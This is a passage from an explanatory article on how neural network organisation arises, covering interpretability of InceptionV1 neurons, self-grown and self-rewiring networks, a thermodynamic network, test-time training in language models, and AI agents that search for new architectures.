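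The limit applies to following the steps, which some tasks don't require. Six moves of three places around a dial have the same result as one move of 18 places, so a network that learns this shortcut needs only one step.

### What a fixed design can imitate

Many wiring patterns are still possible within these limits. A layer that connects 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 connections, and keeping or silencing each one gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, a number with 3,011 digits. One of these patterns connects each unit to a small patch of an image, as in the *convolutional* networks that engineers designed to recognise pictures. Training could in principle turn the general layer into this specialised one.

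A fixed design can even act like a network that rewrites its own weights. *Memoir* (2026) notes that *linear attention*, the simplified form from the comparison with gradient descent, is mathematically equivalent to a fast-weight program. Such a program changes a set of temporary weights with each new token. In the earlier example, the prompt gave the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asked what goes with 3. A single temporary weight starts at 0, rises to 1 × 2 = 2 after the first pair and to 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 after the second. Multiplying it by 3 and by the scaling factor of 0.1 gives 3, the number the attention head produced, without any change to the permanent weights.

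So a network with a fixed design can process information in different ways. But even if it can imitate another design, training isn't necessarily likely to give it the weights to do so, and details of the design affect which weights it learns.

### How design faults can tangle neurons

An old image-recognition network called InceptionV1 may be an example. One of its neurons became famous because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers attributed such neurons to *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

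Nick Cammarata helped propose this explanation, but he rejects it for InceptionV1 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He now blames faults in the architecture that made the later layers "overflow" and weak tools that made the result look worse. For instance, the cat-and-car neuron responds to V-shaped outlines, including those of flames and foxes, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

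Cammarata's main evidence comes from comparing two versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding ordinary improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100 per cent of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. When he retrained the original design, the deep layers came out messy again, so an unlucky training run does not explain the difference.

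*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* gives an independent reason to suspect the old design. The network predates the training method Adam and batch normalisation, which keeps activations in a suitable range. The paper suggests that gradients reached the early layers poorly and left their feature detectors messy.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. On this account, larger networks divide concepts more finely, but in the same kind of way.

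The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis. Its preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job. Neel Nanda objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* found that image models with better classification scores tended to have less interpretable units, so better learning does not always make neurons clearer. It also found that a layer's position and width affect how interpretable its units are, which supports the more basic point that design matters.

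Interpretable neurons show what each unit responds to, not how the units share work, so they are not evidence of a new general organisation. The comparison does give researchers a reason to vary the design before they treat a pattern as a general result of learning, because a pattern that disappears after a routine improvement was partly a product of the old design.

### Growing a network from one cell

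Some researchers have tried to make a network's wiring form without a plan. In the developing eye, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before it can respond to light, and these waves help wire it to the brain. Raghavan and Thomson (2019), in *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise*, imitated this process in a simulation.

Their network starts as a single cell, which divides to fill a first layer. Some of the new cells also divide upwards and form a second layer. Each cell in the first layer excites others within 2 units and inhibits those more than 4 units away. Random noise then sets off patches of activity that travel across the layer.

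At first, every unit in the second layer is connected to the whole first layer. When a patch becomes active, the second-layer units compete, and only the one with the strongest response can learn. It strengthens its connections to the active cells, and the program then rescales all its connections to keep their average the same. Suppose a unit has four connections of strength 1 and adds 1 to the two that lead to active cells. The strengths become 2, 2, 1 and 1, which are rescaled to 1.33, 1.33, 0.67 and 0.67. If the same two cells are active again, the strengths become 1.56, 1.56, 0.44 and 0.44 after rescaling.

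Neighbouring cells tend to be active together, so each second-layer unit ends up connected to one small patch. Over 95 per cent of first-layer cells connected upwards through well-defined patches. Convolutional networks have a similar arrangement, called *pooling*, but an engineer specifies it. When Raghavan and Thomson disabled some of the cells, the patches formed again around the damage.

This is a clear case of self-organisation because the rule uses no labels or measure of error, and neither the researchers nor any cell specifies which cells will form a patch. The researchers did choose the distances, the connection strengths and the limits on cell division, and these choices make the result predictable. Waves 6 units across produced patches of 4 units, and waves 10 units across produced patches of 7.

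The practical benefit was small. The researchers grew 11 networks and trained a simple classifier on each one's output to recognise handwritten digits. Average accuracy was 90 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for random connections and 90.5 per cent for hand-designed patches, the existing design that the grown networks had recreated.

### Evolving the rule for growth

In *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023) let a computer search for the growth rule as well. Every node runs a copy of the same small program, itself a neural network. Nodes exchange information with their neighbours, and the program decides from a node's state whether that node should produce a new one. The new node connects to its parent and to the parent's neighbours. Another part of the program sets the weight between each pair of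 connected nodes.

An evolutionary algorithm tested populations of 512 such programs and favoured those whose networks did well. For CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, the best program grew one node into 10 nodes with 33 connections over four cycles. This network got the maximum score of 500 in all 100 trials. For a simulated moon landing, a program grew a network with 16 nodes and 78 connections, which scored 116 on average, below the 200 that counts as a solution.

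Najarro and colleagues also trained a version of the program by gradient descent and compared different amounts of growth.

| Growth steps | Nodes, CartPole | Score, CartPole | Nodes, moon landing | Score, moon landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 123 | 13 | 24 |
| 12 | 13 | 257 | 19 | 68 |
| 24 | 19 | 334 | 25 | 100 |
| 48 | 31 | 500 | 37 | 130 |
| 64 | 39 | 500 | 45 | 112 |
| 128 | 71 | 500 | 77 | 110 |

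Growth helped up to a point, but beyond that, larger networks did no better at balancing the pole and worse at landing. This is another reason to doubt that size alone makes useful order more likely.

Biological growth is efficient partly because a small set of genes can describe an enormous brain. These growth programs, by contrast, were often larger than the networks they grew. The CartPole program had 162 adjustable parameters, about five times the number of connections in the finished network. People also set the starting node, the number of growth cycles, the inputs and outputs, and the score. Once evolved, a program grew the same network regardless of what that network later experienced.

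### Rewiring during use

*Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) removed that last restriction. In its networks, connections appear and disappear while the network is controlling something. At each step, one function gives every permitted pair of nodes a probability of forming a connection, based on the states of the two nodes. Another gives each existing connection a probability of disappearing. The weights also change, in response to activity and the latest reward.

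The clearest result came from a foraging task on a track of five cells. Food lay at one end and had a 50 per cent chance of moving to the other each time the task restarted. Some networks grew connections towards the output for the better direction and pruned those leading to the other output. Networks that could rewire did better on average than those that could change only their weights, although the best networks of each kind did about equally well.

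In CartPole, networks with fixed wiring failed completely, while some that could rewire learned to balance the pole. Part of the difference may come from the size of the rule, which had 1,854 adjustable parameters in the rewiring version and 1,468 in the other. Rewiring made no significant difference in most versions of a double-pendulum task, and it performed worse than fixed wiring when the network started fully connected. In a single-pendulum task, only a few runs succeeded, all of which started without connections.

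These networks can add connections that a fixed design rules out, but only from the set the researchers allowed. The number of nodes stayed fixed at 32 or 64, and inputs could not connect directly to outputs. Evolution produced the rewiring rule over at least 10,000 generations, and the rule did not change during a network's lifetime. Plantec and colleagues saw no noticeable structure in the finished wiring, so a network can rewire itself successfully without developing a recognisable new architecture.

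### A network driven by electric charge

*Thermodynamic Neural Network* (Hylton, 2020) describes a laptop simulation of the system closest to the argument from physics. The system's nodes each hold a potential between −1 and 1 and pass electric charge to one another. The charge a connection carries equals the potential times the connection's weight. A node tends to take the potential that moves the most charge through it, with some randomness that depends on temperature.

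Suppose a charge of 1 arrives and the node passes on 0.8. Once the node's energy has settled, the remaining 0.2 adjusts the weights involved, so less charge is usually left over the next time. Weights not involved in the choice don't change. Hylton intended this to protect what the network had learned under other conditions.

The simulations had between 900 and 40,000 nodes. Without outside input, nodes formed large regions with a common pattern, and lower temperatures generally made the regions larger and longer-lasting. In one network of 40,000 randomly connected nodes, nearly the whole network oscillated in unison within a narrow range of temperatures. Hylton also connected a network of 10,000 nodes to ten pairs of outside nodes that switched between positive and negative. The network became better at linking opposite potentials and at keeping conflicting ones apart, though some regions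 failed to switch.

Hylton concludes that the transport and dissipation of conserved quantities, such as charge, drive self-organisation in open systems. The simulation cannot establish such a general law, because Hylton chose its energy formula, after much experimentation, to reward the transport of charge. The network did become ordered, but Hylton did not test whether it could do anything besides transport charge, such as recognise images, so the simulation does not show that this order can lead to useful processing.

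The network also differs from convection because part of its learned pattern remained each time Hylton switched off the outside nodes that drove it, and the weights largely kept their sizes. Although the weights adapted, Hylton had set the possible connections in advance.

### Language models that keep learning

Researchers are also letting much larger networks change their weights during use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) defines *test-time training* as training that can set a different learning problem for each case the model is given. A chatbot that its developers retrain every hour does not qualify, because all users get the same model at any given moment.

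According to *Continual Learning in Transition*, the method trains parts of the model by next-token prediction on text as the model reads it, so the weights absorb information from earlier passages. Each gradient runs backwards from the output, so the updates also let late layers influence earlier ones in a way that doesn't depend on the chosen token.

Such changes do not always last. *Nested Learning* (2025), from Google researchers, argues that test-time training is a form of learning from context, because the new knowledge is gone once the context is removed. It describes a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds, with the original training as the slowest.

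IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Hope, a Google prototype in which fast-changing parts handle the immediate context and slower ones store more stable patterns. Hope did better than a standard transformer on tests of language modelling and common sense, but these scores don't show whether what each part did changed during use. The designers had decided which parts would change and how often.

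Lasting updates risk *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what the weights already store. This happens because tasks share weights. In the earlier example with one shared weight, a step that helped task A made task B worse. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a model on 20 facts one at a time and tests whether the earlier facts remain usable. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said that Hope's results do not resolve forgetting.

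Developers also have a practical reason to keep weights frozen, because tests on one version of a model may no longer apply once its weights change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes this loss of certification as a bigger drawback than computing time. It proposes a way for a released model to update its weights in sequence without changing the file that people tested. Even so, a model that has learned something new can behave in ways the original tests didn't cover.

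### When AI agents design the network

All these systems work within a fixed design, whereas AI agents can now change the design from one network to the next. Conventional *neural architecture search* chooses among options that engineers have listed. If they list four options for each of ten layers, the search can consider 4¹⁰, or about a million, designs and cannot find any others.

Language models make the search less restricted because they can write new code. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting network and a set of variations on it, which a conventional algorithm then searches. In *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), agents write complete designs without a starting network or a list of options, then develop new ones from the records of earlier generations.

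*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a simple version of the process, Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*. An agent edits the program that trains a small model, runs it for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts unseen text. It keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise undoes it. One processor can run at most 288 experiments a day.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger search for new forms of linear attention. The system ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 state-of-the-art designs. The best one's improvement over DeltaNet, an earlier design, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, a well-known competitor.

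These are new designs in the full sense, and no person planned their details. But they are not self-organised, because an agent specifies each design in code before any network has it. Counting the agent as part of the system doesn't change this, because one part would still be specifying the order for the rest. The process is closer to evolution by selection, except that an intelligent agent produces the variation instead of random mutation.

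People also still direct the search. *ArchAgent* (2026), which applies a similar method to computer hardware, explains that a programmer normally supplies the instructions, the evaluation criteria and a first solution. *EvoTreeNAD* needs no first solution, but its agents still need a measure of success. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) uses architecture discovery to test automated research partly because architecture discovery has such a clear objective.

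Once training begins, a network that an agent designed can develop an unplanned organisation just as one designed by a person can.
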